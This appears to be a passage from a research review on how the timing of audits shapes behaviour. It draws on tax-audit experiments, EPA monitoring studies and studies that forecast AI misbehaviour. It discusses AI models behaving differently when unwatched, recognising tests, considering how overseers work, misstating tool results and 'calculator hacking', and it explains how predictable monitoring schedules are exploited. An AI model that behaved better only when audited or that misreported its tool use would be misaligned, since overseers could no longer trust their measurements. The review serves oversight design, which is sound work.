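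Bruttel and Friehe suggest that people judge the new rules against what they were used to, so that a loss under the old rules still affects what feels like a loss now. People might also stay close to their earlier declarations. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Inattention is less likely, because participants had to confirm that they had read about the change, and those who clicked through the message quickly didn't react less than the others.

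If earlier oversight has a lasting effect, a simulation has to account for it. A developer who tested one group only under the high fine would predict that people declare 47% of their income, but people who had previously faced low fines declared 32%. The last row is discouraging for overseers who plan to relax their audits, because on the raw averages, ten rounds of closer auditing left almost no extra honesty once the audit rate fell.

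Developers could run the same comparison on an AI model by giving it identical tasks and rules after different audit histories. A model that keeps no memory of earlier tasks shouldn't show any lasting effect, but one that keeps notes between sessions might.

### Behaviour just after an audit

Even when the audit rate never changes, individual audits can affect behaviour. In Bruttel and Friehe's regression, people declared less in the round after a fine. When asked later, 15 of 180 participants said they had thought another audit was less likely. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after the mistaken belief that a shell won't land in the same place twice.

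Kasper and Rablen (2023), in *Tax compliance after an audit*, studied the effect with 273 participants in Vienna and asked them in every round how likely they thought an audit was. One group knew that the audit rate was always 10%. A second group knew only that it was between 5% and 15%. In the third group, auditors picked the 10% who had reported the least income that round.

In the first group, the share of income that people reported fell by 13.2 percentage points after an audit. Their estimate of the audit rate also fell, by 4.3 points, although they saw the true rate on screen every round and earned money for accurate answers. In the second group, compliance fell by 2.8 points, which could be due to chance. In the third, it rose by 19.2 points. Kasper and Rablen attribute the rise largely to learning, since participants found out from an audit that they were reporting less than most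 others.

Learning probably explains part of the rise, because audited people in the third group also raised their estimates of how much others reported. But some of the rise would have happened anyway. The rule selected people for audit in rounds when they had reported unusually little, and an unusually low report tends to be followed by a higher one. Someone who flipped a coin each round to decide whether to report everything or nothing would also appear more honest, on average, after an audit.

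Kasper and Rablen raise another difficulty with the first two groups. People who already report everything can't become more honest after an audit, and people who report nothing can't become less honest without one. Leaving out those cases turns the 13.2-point fall into a 7.3-point rise. But this correction seems to go too far, because it keeps only audited people who could increase their reports and unaudited people who could reduce them. It would show a large rise for the coin-flipper too. The audits in the first group were random, so the original comparison, which shows a fall, is more reliable.

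If a model reacts to individual audits, its measured violation rate can depend on how often the overseers audit. Suppose a model commits violations on 1% of tasks normally and on 2% of tasks that come straight after an audit. At a 50% audit rate, half of all tasks follow an audit, so the measured rate would average 1.5%. At a 10% audit rate, it would average 1.1%. If the model behaved better after an audit, tests at the higher audit rate would make it look safer than it would be at the lower one. Field studies of taxpayers more often find better behaviour after an audit, perhaps because real taxpayers don't know the audit rate and can learn from being audited. The direction of the effect in an AI system could similarly depend on what information the system already has about the audit rule.

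### Small stakes and short horizons

The stakes in these experiments were very small. In Cason and Gangadharan's experiment, 1,500 experimental dollars were worth one US dollar, so the heavy fine of 300 was 20 cents. Participants typically earned about $13 for 45 minutes. It is hard to tell how their mistakes would change with higher stakes, because the experiment never changed the overall scale of the payoffs. With a compliance cost of 200 and a 90% chance of return, the noisy-choice model predicts violations 29% of the time in the heavy group. With all payoffs ten times larger, it would predict about 0.2% if μ stayed the same, but still 29% if μ grew in proportion to the payoffs. The experiment fits both assumptions equally well.

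The students also committed violations between a fifth and nine tenths of the time, so 5,764 choices were plenty for estimating μ. At a violation rate of 1 in 50,000, the same number of choices would probably contain no violations. The students' mistakes also don't give a good estimate of an AI model's, because a model might calculate its chances more accurately.

The experiments also end too soon to show how long the effects last. Bruttel and Friehe followed people for only ten rounds after the rules changed. In a deployment of 100,000 tasks, an effect that disappeared over the next ten rounds would hardly matter, but a permanent one could change the violation rate for almost all the tasks.

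## Field studies of pollution monitoring and enforcement

Breaking American air pollution rules can cost a company or a county far more than the 20 cents a student could lose to a heavy fine in the laboratory, and the records cover many years. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has also used both kinds of changing oversight. It ran many air monitors on a public calendar, and it inspects and fines plants more heavily once they have broken the rules. Economists have estimated how each practice affects pollution.

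### Monitoring one day in six

Under the Clean Air Act, US counties have to keep particulate matter (tiny airborne particles such as soot) below a national limit. The EPA uses monitor readings to decide which counties meet it. If a county fails, its state has to impose stricter permits and controls on local industry, and may lose federal money for roads. Many monitors collect particles on a filter, which a technician has to pick up for laboratory analysis. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a site cost about $41,000 a year to run every day and $21,000 to run one day in six, and it let many sites follow the cheaper schedule. At the end of each year, it published the monitoring dates for the next year.

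Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, tested whether the air was dirtier on the days between a monitor's readings. The monitor records nothing on those days, so Zou used data from a NASA satellite that passes over at about 10:30 each morning. Its instrument estimates how many particles are above each 10-by-10-kilometre square from the way they scatter and absorb sunlight. The estimates cover the whole column of air rather than just the air people breathe, but they correlate strongly with readings on the ground.

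The six-day cycle rules out most other explanations. Because a week has seven days, monitoring falls equally often on each day of the week, and neither the weather nor factory shifts follow a six-day pattern. Zou estimated β in the equation

log(particles) = β × (1 on unmonitored days, 0 on monitored days) + controls

where the controls cover the site, season, day of the week and weather. When β is small, it is roughly the proportional difference between the two kinds of day. Around 1,193 one-in-six-day sites between 2001 and 2013, the air was 1.6% more polluted on unmonitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Pollution was flat across the five unmonitored days and dipped on the monitored one.

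The table compares this gap with the gaps in places where people had less reason to track the monitoring schedule. The confidence intervals come from Zou's standard errors.

| Sites | Extra pollution on unmonitored days | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One day in six | 1.6% | 0.9% to 2.3% |
| One day in three | 0.3% | −0.1% to 0.7% |
| Every day, tested with the one-in-six calendar | 0.2% | −1.3% to 1.8% |
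| One day in six, before the site closed | 2.1% | 0.7% to 3.5% |
| The same places after it closed | −0.1% | −1.3% to 1.1% |

The daily sites are weaker evidence than they look, because their confidence interval is wide enough to include 1.6%. The 490 closed sites are more convincing. Zou used the calendar to identify the days they would have run after closing, and found that the gap had disappeared. Zou also found no gap around more than 800 monitors for hazardous pollutants, which mostly follow the same calendar but have no legal limit to enforce.

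After the monitoring sites closed, pollution rose by about 2% on the former monitoring days and hardly changed on other days, compared with similar sites in the same state that stayed open. People had apparently been reducing pollution on monitored days rather than moving it to unmonitored ones. Although the readings were accurate for the days they covered, they were a poor guide to the rest of the year.

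### Where the gap was largest

The average gap is small partly because most counties had little to gain. The gap was more than 7% in counties where fine particles had averaged above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time, in the previous month. Counties with recent pollution far below the limit had no gap. Pollution two or more months earlier, or in later months, made no detectable difference to the gap.

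Somebody was therefore probably reacting to recent readings. Local governments have last month's readings, which factories usually don't. Zou examined 6,232 public warnings that asked people to drive less or save energy because of bad air, and found that local governments were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitoring day. That is only about 100 extra warnings in ten years, far too few to explain the whole gap. The increase shows that some officials timed their actions to the monitoring schedule, but not that they coordinated with factories.

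The size of the gap also depended on how easily polluters could respond. Counties with the largest gaps tended to have more wood-product manufacturing and mining. Wood plants ran at only about 60% of capacity, so they could probably move production between days, whereas coal power plants often run around the clock.

A gap of a few percent between monitored and unmonitored days can change the official result for a county near the limit. If a site averages 14.5 micrograms on monitored days and pollution is 7% higher on all the others, the true average is about 15.3, which is above the limit. Failing the standard triggers stricter oversight, so a predictable monitoring schedule can also stop an adaptive rule from tightening oversight when it should.

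### The Inspector General's evaluation

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) used newer data, from 2014 to 2020. The investigators estimated fine-particle levels around 1,187 monitoring sites with a model that combines satellite data, ground readings and weather, then compared the levels when the sites were online and offline. On average, estimated pollution was about 4% higher when sites that sample daily were offline, and about 9% higher when sites that sample every third day were offline. The result for sites that sample every sixth day was inconclusive.

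Daily sites have no scheduled days off, so the calendar can't explain the 4%. The EPA Office of Inspector General suggests that local agencies could schedule maintenance for days when they expect bad air. Agencies generally need to report only 75% of scheduled samples, and the EPA checks very few of the reasons they give for missing ones. In a 2024 review of the San Francisco Bay Area's agency, the EPA examined about 20 data points in detail, out of an estimated 446,000 for fine particles alone. However, the Inspector General's office found no improper use of these explanations, and smoke or extreme heat might also disable monitors on bad days.

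They then tested 877 sites individually. Of the 423 that had run intermittently, 151 (36%) had significantly worse air when offline and only 17 had significantly better air. Of the 609 daily sites, 22 had significantly worse air when offline and 24 had significantly better air, so daily sites showed no general tendency towards worse air during outages. Taking the gap into account would move 31 (18%) of the 173 sites with worse air when offline from meeting to failing the stricter limit of 9 micrograms that the EPA set in 2024.

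According to the evaluation, none of this shows malicious behaviour at any particular site. Its only example of a company reacting to a monitor is an allegation. A news organisation reported that a company in Texas had used the state's readings, updated every five minutes, to change its emissions and reduce the pollution detected nearby. Oklahoma withdrew access to such readings from another of the company's plants after receiving a similar allegation.

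The evaluation's results differ from Zou's. Zou found a gap at one-in-six-day sites and almost none at one-in-three-day sites, whereas the investigators found a large gap at one-in-three-day sites and could draw no conclusion about one-in-six-day sites. One reason may be that Zou compared scheduled days with unscheduled days, while the investigators compared days when a site ran with days when it didn't. The EPA sets the schedule in advance, but outages don't happen at random. The national comparison also didn't adjust for season or location, so if sites in smoky areas missed more samples, a gap could appear without anyone changing their behaviour. The investigators acknowledged that the simple design and the inclusion of wildfires may have made their estimates less accurate. The EPA said its own analyses didn't support the findings, but it didn't share those analyses with the investigators.

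Zou's 1.6% is therefore more reliable than the 9%. To learn whether an AI model behaves differently when unwatched, overseers should likewise compare the tasks randomly selected for audit with those not selected. Comparing the tasks that auditors actually checked with the rest could be misleading if auditors skip difficult tasks when they are busy.

The EPA Office of Inspector General made two recommendations:

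- Give the calendar only to state, local and tribal monitoring agencies and their laboratories, and discourage them from sharing it.
- Regularly screen for underreporting by comparing monitoring sites with other sources of pollution data.

The EPA agreed to both. It had already stopped posting the calendar in December 2024, and it committed to having a screening tool for fine particles by January 30, 2026. Screening looks more useful than keeping the calendar secret, because local agencies still receive the dates and Zou's evidence suggests that local governments may be part of the problem. Anyone who learns one date in a strict six-day cycle can also work out the others.

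In the theory of randomised inspection, unpredictable dates work better, but Zou points out that sending technicians at short notice is hard to organise. Monitors that run continuously may be an easier solution. By 2025, they cost about $22,000 a year, compared with $41,000 for filter-based monitors. The share of fine-particle sites that run intermittently fell from 58% in 2014 to 20% in 2023.

### Heavier enforcement for repeat offenders

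The EPA also treats individual plants according to their record. A plant can be in compliance, a regular violator, or a high priority violator, a label for serious or repeated violations that lasts until the plant has resolved all of them. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) shows that between 2007 and 2013, inspections, violations and fines were all much higher at each successive status. According to an earlier version of the paper, regulators inspected 8% of plants in compliance, 23% of regular violators and 40% of high priority violators in an average quarter. Average fines per quarter were about $40, $610 and $8,050, respectively.

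These figures alone don't show that escalation reduces pollution, since worse plants would attract more inspections and fines anyway. In theory, escalation helps by giving plants time to fix a problem. In a two-period example from the paper's appendix, Blundell and colleagues consider a plant that has just had a violation. Fining it immediately can't affect a repair it hasn't had a chance to make. If the regulator instead waits until the second period and fines the plant only for failing to invest in a repair, the plant has the same reason to invest, and the regulator may never have to collect a fine. Harrington's model of two inspection groups relies on a similar threat.

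To measure the effect, Blundell and colleagues built a model in which the same steps repeat every quarter:

1. The regulator decides whether to inspect the plant.
2. The regulator records any violation, sets any fine and updates the plant's status.
3. If the plant is out of compliance, it decides whether to invest in pollution control, which makes a return to compliance more likely over the next two quarters.

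The probabilities depend on the plant's region, industry, potential harm, status, past violations and recent investments. Together these play the same role as the protocol state in an AI deployment. A high priority violator that doesn't invest always keeps that status for the next quarter. If it invests, it has a 49% chance of returning to compliance and a 26% chance of becoming a regular violator.

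The plant compares the cost of investing, c, with the future benefit, G, which is how much lower it expects its later costs from enforcement and investment to be. With random variation in costs, the probability that it invests is

1 / (1 + exp(c − βG))

where β discounts the future by a little over 1% per quarter. This is the same kind of noisy choice that described the students' behaviour in the laboratory. For the most common type of plant, the estimates imply a 9% chance of investing if there is no future benefit, 21% if the discounted benefit is worth $200,000 in fines, and 50% if it is worth $450,000. The benefit depends on everything the regulator and the plant might do later, so the calculation has to solve for the plant's best plan in every state at once.

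Blundell and colleagues estimated the model from about 2.4 million quarterly records of 107,705 plants. They estimated how the regulator acted in each state directly from the records, without assuming anything about its goals. For the plants, they solved the plant's problem under many possible combinations of costs and found the mixture of those combinations that best matched the records. Plants clearly differed. About 30% of investments were followed by another at the same plant within six quarters, compared with the 2.3% expected if investments were random. Six types of plant made up nearly 98% of the mixture.

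The records don't list investments directly, so the researchers mostly inferred them from notes that a violation had been resolved. In Texas, they checked these inferences against state data on pollution-control equipment. For plants in both datasets, 45% of the inferred investments matched a new device within four quarters, so the measure is informative but rough.

### What happens without escalation

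Blundell and colleagues then calculated how plants would behave if regular and high priority violators faced the same fines and the high priority label had no cost of its own. They kept total fines constant in one version and pollution damages constant in another. The table's investment row is their overall investment rate divided by the share of plants in violation, because in the model only those plants invest.

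| | Current rule | Equal fines, same total | Equal fines, same damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants in compliance | 95.1% | 66.7% | 94.5% |
| High priority violators | 1.4% | 30.8% | 2.8% |
| Violating plants that invest each quarter | 11% | 1.4% | 12% |
| Average fine per plant each quarter | $320 | $320 | $1,980 |
| Pollution damages per plant each quarter | $1.53 million | $4.04 million | $1.53 million |

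Removing escalation raises pollution damages by 164% if total fines stay the same. Without escalation, keeping damages at their current level would require raising fines by 519%. Making escalation steeper by doubling the fines for high-priority violators cuts damages by only about 3%.

A forecast that held plants' behaviour fixed would miss all of this. An analyst might measure how often plants invest in each state under the current rule, then simulate the new fines with those rates unchanged. In this model, fines affect pollution only by changing plants' decisions to invest, so the simulation would predict no change in damages, however many years of records went into it. Checking it against past data wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would reproduce outcomes under the current rule almost perfectly.

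Total investment would also be a poor warning sign. It falls only from 0.54% to 0.47% of all plants per quarter, because each violating plant is now much less likely to invest but there are far more of them.

The 164% increase in damages is uncertain because the $4.04 million estimate has a standard error of $1.19 million. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to about 300%. The result also depends on differences between plants. In the earlier version of the paper, Blundell and colleagues fitted a model in which all plants had the same average costs, and damages rose by only 21%. When the model includes different types of plants, some almost stop investing once escalation is removed, and they stay in violation for a very long time.

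### Comparing the two practices

In both cases, polluters responded to what they expected the regulator to do next. Because the calendar was published, they knew which days were monitored and cut pollution only on those days, which made the official readings too low. Escalation, by contrast, apparently reduces pollution overall, because leaving a violation unresolved makes later ones more expensive.

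These findings don't establish that adaptive oversight is generally better than scheduled oversight, since a random schedule would not have told polluters which days were safe. Blundell and colleagues' comparison without escalation changed only the fines and the cost of the label, while inspections still became more frequent as a plant's status got worse. They couldn't test a different inspection rule because it might change which violations come to light in ways the data don't show. Their result supports escalating penalties, but it doesn't show whether raising the audit rate after a catch works better than keeping it constant.

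The two estimates also rest on different kinds of evidence. Zou measured an actual difference, and the calendar assigned days almost as well as a random draw would have. This is strong evidence that the calendar caused the gap, but it doesn't show who was responsible. Because nobody tried a random calendar, it also doesn't show how much one would have helped.

Blundell and colleagues' 164% estimate is for a system of enforcement that didn't exist during the period they studied. They could estimate it because fines and inspections escalate differently across regions and industries, which helps to show how much each matters to plants. But the estimate assumes that plants plan ahead, understand how regulators behave, and would have the same underlying costs under that system. It leaves out smaller improvements to how plants operate, so the true effect of escalation might be larger. A direct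 test would require regulators to remove escalation for a random group of plants.

### Limits of the comparison with AI systems

Companies want to avoid fines, and local governments want to avoid sanctions. Nobody knows whether an AI model has any equivalent of these penalties or of those in the inspection games, so a threat of stricter oversight may not improve its behaviour as it does a plant's. A schedule of checks could still matter if the model behaves differently whenever it has evidence that nobody is checking, whether or not it plans ahead.

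Regulators who escalate penalties also tolerate some first violations to discourage repeated ones. Blundell and colleagues calculated that if fines equalled the extra damage a plant caused, the share of regular violators would fall from 3.5% to 1.6% and damages would fall by about 14%, but average fines would be 173 times as high. Regulators can accept the current compromise because they care about total pollution over many plants and years. Like Harrington's rule, this compromise is much less suited to deployment-level safety.

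The pollution estimates also cover far more independent actors than a typical AI deployment has. They average over more than a hundred thousand plants with different owners and costs. A company may run thousands of copies of a single AI model, but the copies would probably all respond to a change in oversight in similar ways. An average across many kinds of model could therefore be a poor forecast for any one of them.

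Zou's method may apply to AI deployments better than the results do. The satellite couldn't show whether a particular factory had broken the law, but it covered every place on both monitored and unmonitored days. An automated check of every task could do the same for an AI deployment, even if it is too unreliable to replace audits. Suppose the check flags 30% of violations and 1% of harmless tasks, and the model commits violations on 0.5% of tasks during announced audit periods and 1% at other times. With about 90,000 tasks from audit periods and as many from other times, overseers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The announced periods would have to come at random times, and the check would have to be equally good at spotting violations during and outside them. If the model hid its violations better when it expected an audit, the check would exaggerate the difference.

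## Forecasts of AI behaviour compared with later records

Some AI researchers have forecast how often a model would misbehave and then compared the forecast with a much larger set of results. Their forecasts don't cover oversight that changes as results come in. But any estimate of a deployment's safety needs a rate of misbehaviour, and these comparisons show how wrong a forecast of that rate can be.

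### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

A developer may test a model on a few hundred queries before release, while its users later send millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in the test. It relies on a query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries may both get harmless answers in a test, although one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in a billion. A test that records only the answers would miss the higher probability, which is a warning of failures after release.

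If users send n queries and the model answers each of them once, the aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Here pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i. The formula is the same as for scheduled oversight, except that the probabilities vary by query rather than by date. The aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is very dangerous.

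The formula leaves out oversight. If the oversight schedule is fixed, the developer can multiply each pᵢ by the chance that the overseers would miss a bad answer to that query. If oversight follows an adaptive rule, the developer would have to use the elicitation probabilities in a simulation instead.

Much of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, and a small test may contain none of them. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate from the highest probabilities in the test. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, they assume that for high scores

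log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the highest score among n queries, they extend the line to the point where S is 1/n. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line, because the tails of many distributions approach this shape. But it doesn't guarantee that a small test reaches far enough into the tail for the line to be straight.

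For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another quarter with every tenfold increase in queries, to 4.5 for one query in 10,000 and about 3.4 for one in 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 queries would have an elicitation probability of roughly 1 in 2,400. A test that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly find nothing.

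Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, so they could make forecasts from a small sample and check them against a much larger sample. When they used 900 queries to forecast the misuse risk across 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

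A factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety decision. If the true chance of harm over a deployment is 10%, a tenfold error in the underlying probability could produce an estimate of 1% or 65%. The method was also less accurate when all the test sizes, down to 100 queries, were included. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were then within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The other 28% must therefore have missed by an average factor of at least 3,000. The absolute errors were small because nearly all the probabilities were tiny.

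The straight line still did better than the alternative, a bell curve fitted to all the scores. Its forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, because this takes little compute. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any query would produce the behaviour more than half of the time. In another experiment, the model answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, and the researchers forecast the highest probability that it would choose a misaligned option, such as one that gave it more power. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage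 points on average, but by 14 points on the questions where a developer most needs a forecast, which are those where no instructions in the test had pushed that probability above 50%.

For a real deployment, the method's most important assumptions are that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries and that adversaries do not adapt their queries to the model's answers. When oversight changes, a third assumption also matters. The method assigns each query one fixed elicitation probability, so it cannot represent a model that answers the same query differently once audits become rarer.

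Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during a deployment and forecasting how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. Overseers could use such a forecast to tighten an adaptive rule before the first failure, though nobody knows yet how often the forecasts would be right.

### Later tests of the straight line

The method did worse when other researchers applied it to real users' prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, took prompts labelled toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested, by factors of 5 to 246.

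These factors exaggerate the typical error. Schwarzer and Niekum forecast from only 44 prompts, and each factor comes from the deployment size where that model's forecast did worst. With 5,000 test prompts and other measures, such as reply length, the forecasts were usually too high. Those measures seem to have a natural ceiling, and the forecast line continues past it. So the direction of the error depends on the behaviour, and developers can't correct for it with a fixed safety margin.

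A forecast can be too low for two main reasons. The true tail may curve away from the fitted line, or the deployment may include a rare kind of query that the test missed. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of a kind that produces a harmful answer half the time, and all other queries are practically safe. A test of 900 queries has a 91% chance of containing none of the rare kind, in which case no line fitted to the results can account for them. A deployment of 90,000 queries contains nine of them on average, so the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 99%.

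Changes in who uses the model, or for what, cause the same problem. In one experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test queries only from the mildest of several families of prompts. The mean squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error in the logarithm of the probability about doubled. They also proved that two sets of queries can look almost identical by standard overall measures and still differ by any amount in their most dangerous queries, if the deployment is large enough. A developer who checks only that this month's traffic resembles last month's on average can therefore miss a change in the queries that cause rare failures.

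They address this by training the model until its tail is easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60. On real prompts, their first attempts ruined the models' ordinary replies, but a gentler version cut the error by a factor of about 3. They warn that training a model to lower a risk score may reduce the score without making the model safer.

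*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a model gives any harmful answer, rather than one with a fixed wording. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when limited to its most likely answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each query, at least one was harmful for 74% of the queries. Rewording a query without changing its meaning could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

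Angell and colleagues then used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded queries to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. This was an easy test. The set contained 25 versions of each of 309 original queries, so a random split almost certainly put versions of every original on both sides. The forecast also covered only a little over twice as many queries as it was based on. The result shows that the probabilities help predict the worst case among similar queries, but not that they would reveal a new kind of query.

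### Simulating a release with old conversations

Developers can avoid some of these problems by testing a new model on what users actually ask. OpenAI's researchers did this in a study of its GPT-5 series. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
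2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind, and use the share of replies that show it as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The study tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern content or conversations that could harm people, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine include making up tool results and claiming that unfinished work is finished. The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations but left out business customers, other developers' applications, and conversations with attachments.

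The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team had seen the real rates. The main results use the revised forecasts, which the researchers couldn't have fitted to the real rates, although they didn't make them fully in advance of the release. The results for two earlier releases are retrospective.

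The simulation's clearest success was in predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Across nine categories of disallowed content and three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of 27 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 (92%). OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, was right in 7 (54%). Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the existing test in 16. Because there were only 13 larger changes, the 95% interval for the simulation's 92% is wide, from 64% to nearly 100%.

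Across 60 pairs of forecasts and outcomes, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. This is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others in every model. For the 20 categories in GPT-5.4, the correlation with the published rates was 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

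In the formal comparison, the simulation did not beat that assumption. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average (p = 0.66). It won in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. A developer doesn't know before release which categories will change, so the 8 out of 11 can't tell them when to trust the simulation. The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies:

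| Behaviour | Rate in GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Rate in GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser tool to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21. If a deployment had a true average of one harmful event, an error of this size would put the estimated chance of at least one at 5% instead of 63%. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

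The third step has a better record on the same behaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. A retrospective search of simulated replies found it, so OpenAI could have known about it before that release. Finding a new problem is easier than measuring it, because a few clear examples are enough to show that it exists.

### Errors from the environment and from the history

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one: a web search, for example, may fail or return different results. The forecast can also be wrong because the old conversations differ from those that users will have with the new model. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate the two causes by also running it on conversations that users had had with it.

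In an invented example, GPT-5.4 misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 simulated replies to GPT-5.2's conversations, 20 of every 100,000 simulated replies to its own conversations, and 60 of every 100,000 real replies. The difference between 10 and 20 comes from the conversation history, because the model and the simulated environment are the same in both runs. The difference between 20 and 60 comes from the environment. The errors multiply, so factors of 2 and 3 make the forecast too low by a factor of 6. If the errors went in opposite directions, they would partly cancel, and the forecast could be close to the real rate despite two large errors.

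In the study, the largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that served users, which they have since fixed. Nobody has yet shown that the next set of forecasts is better. Calculating how much of the error comes from the environment also requires conversations with the new model, so a developer can't use this calculation to correct a forecast before release.

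An agent's environment is harder to copy because the agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and services outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to imitate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees. They gave that model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool calls, and read-only access to some services.

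They then asked a third model to tell real sessions from simulated ones. Without this help, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure was 49.5%, about what guessing would give. GPT-5.4's simulated rates of misbehaviour were close to its real ones, which is more relevant because a session can look real and still produce the wrong rate. This was a rerun of a model already in use, which is easier than forecasting the behaviour of a new one.

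### Rates that change during a deployment

Williams and colleagues also tracked weekly rates of misbehaviour during earlier deployments. In the typical category, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between successive models. The largest changes, however, occurred between models.

If this variation came from users, recent conversations would best predict the near future, and the researchers suggest using them. But OpenAI also updated the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) and made other adjustments while each model was in use. If a rate halves in the week of such an update, the weekly figures can't show whether the update or the users caused the fall. And if a developer makes an adjustment because a rate has jumped, the rate may fall the next week even if the adjustment had no effect, since unusually bad weeks tend to be followed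 by more ordinary ones.

Chance probably also explains some of the variation. The sample for GPT-5.2 contained about 200,000 conversations over seven weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week if they were evenly spread. A behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear about three times a week, and could easily appear once in one week and five times in the next. Seven of the 20 categories had rates of about 11 per 100,000 or less.

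A developer who knows that the system prompt drives the variation should simulate the new model with the new prompt, and using more recent conversations would help little. The variation also makes adaptive oversight harder to design. In the rarer categories, noise would often trigger a rule that tightens audits whenever a weekly rate doubles, and a simulation with one constant rate would not show how often this happens.

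### What the simulation leaves out

The new model writes only the last reply in each conversation, and the earlier replies come from the old model. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in early experiments where the new model wrote several replies. A single reply may be enough for estimating average rates in chat, but it can't reveal a failure that builds up over many steps.

Old conversations also can't show how a model responds to a change in oversight, because they record only its behaviour under the oversight in force at the time. If OpenAI planned to halve its checks after a month without incidents, no old conversation would show how the model behaves once it notices the change.

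The method's strongest advantage is that its tests look like ordinary use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would otherwise. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's real conversations with simulated ones and with standard tests for scheming, which means secretly working against the developer's wishes:

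| | Real use | Simulation | Tests for scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | Nearly 100% |
| The model's written reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 27% |
| Its reasoning considers how its overseers work | 0.12% | 0.08% | 62% |

If a model can't tell a simulation from real use, it has no basis for behaving differently in the two. For a system that waits for an opportunity to act, simulated replies are therefore better evidence than replies to a test it can easily recognise. The evidence is still indirect, because the last two rows depend on the model writing down what it has noticed, and future models may do this less. A simulation can also pass for real use in general without resembling the particular moment when such a system would act.

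Deployment simulations can also miss very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Even the search for new kinds of misbehaviour in 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations could rule out only behaviours more common than about 3 in 100,000, and only by assuming that it would find anything that occurred at least ten times. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes the same criticism of deployment simulation and proposes a way to estimate rare behaviours directly.

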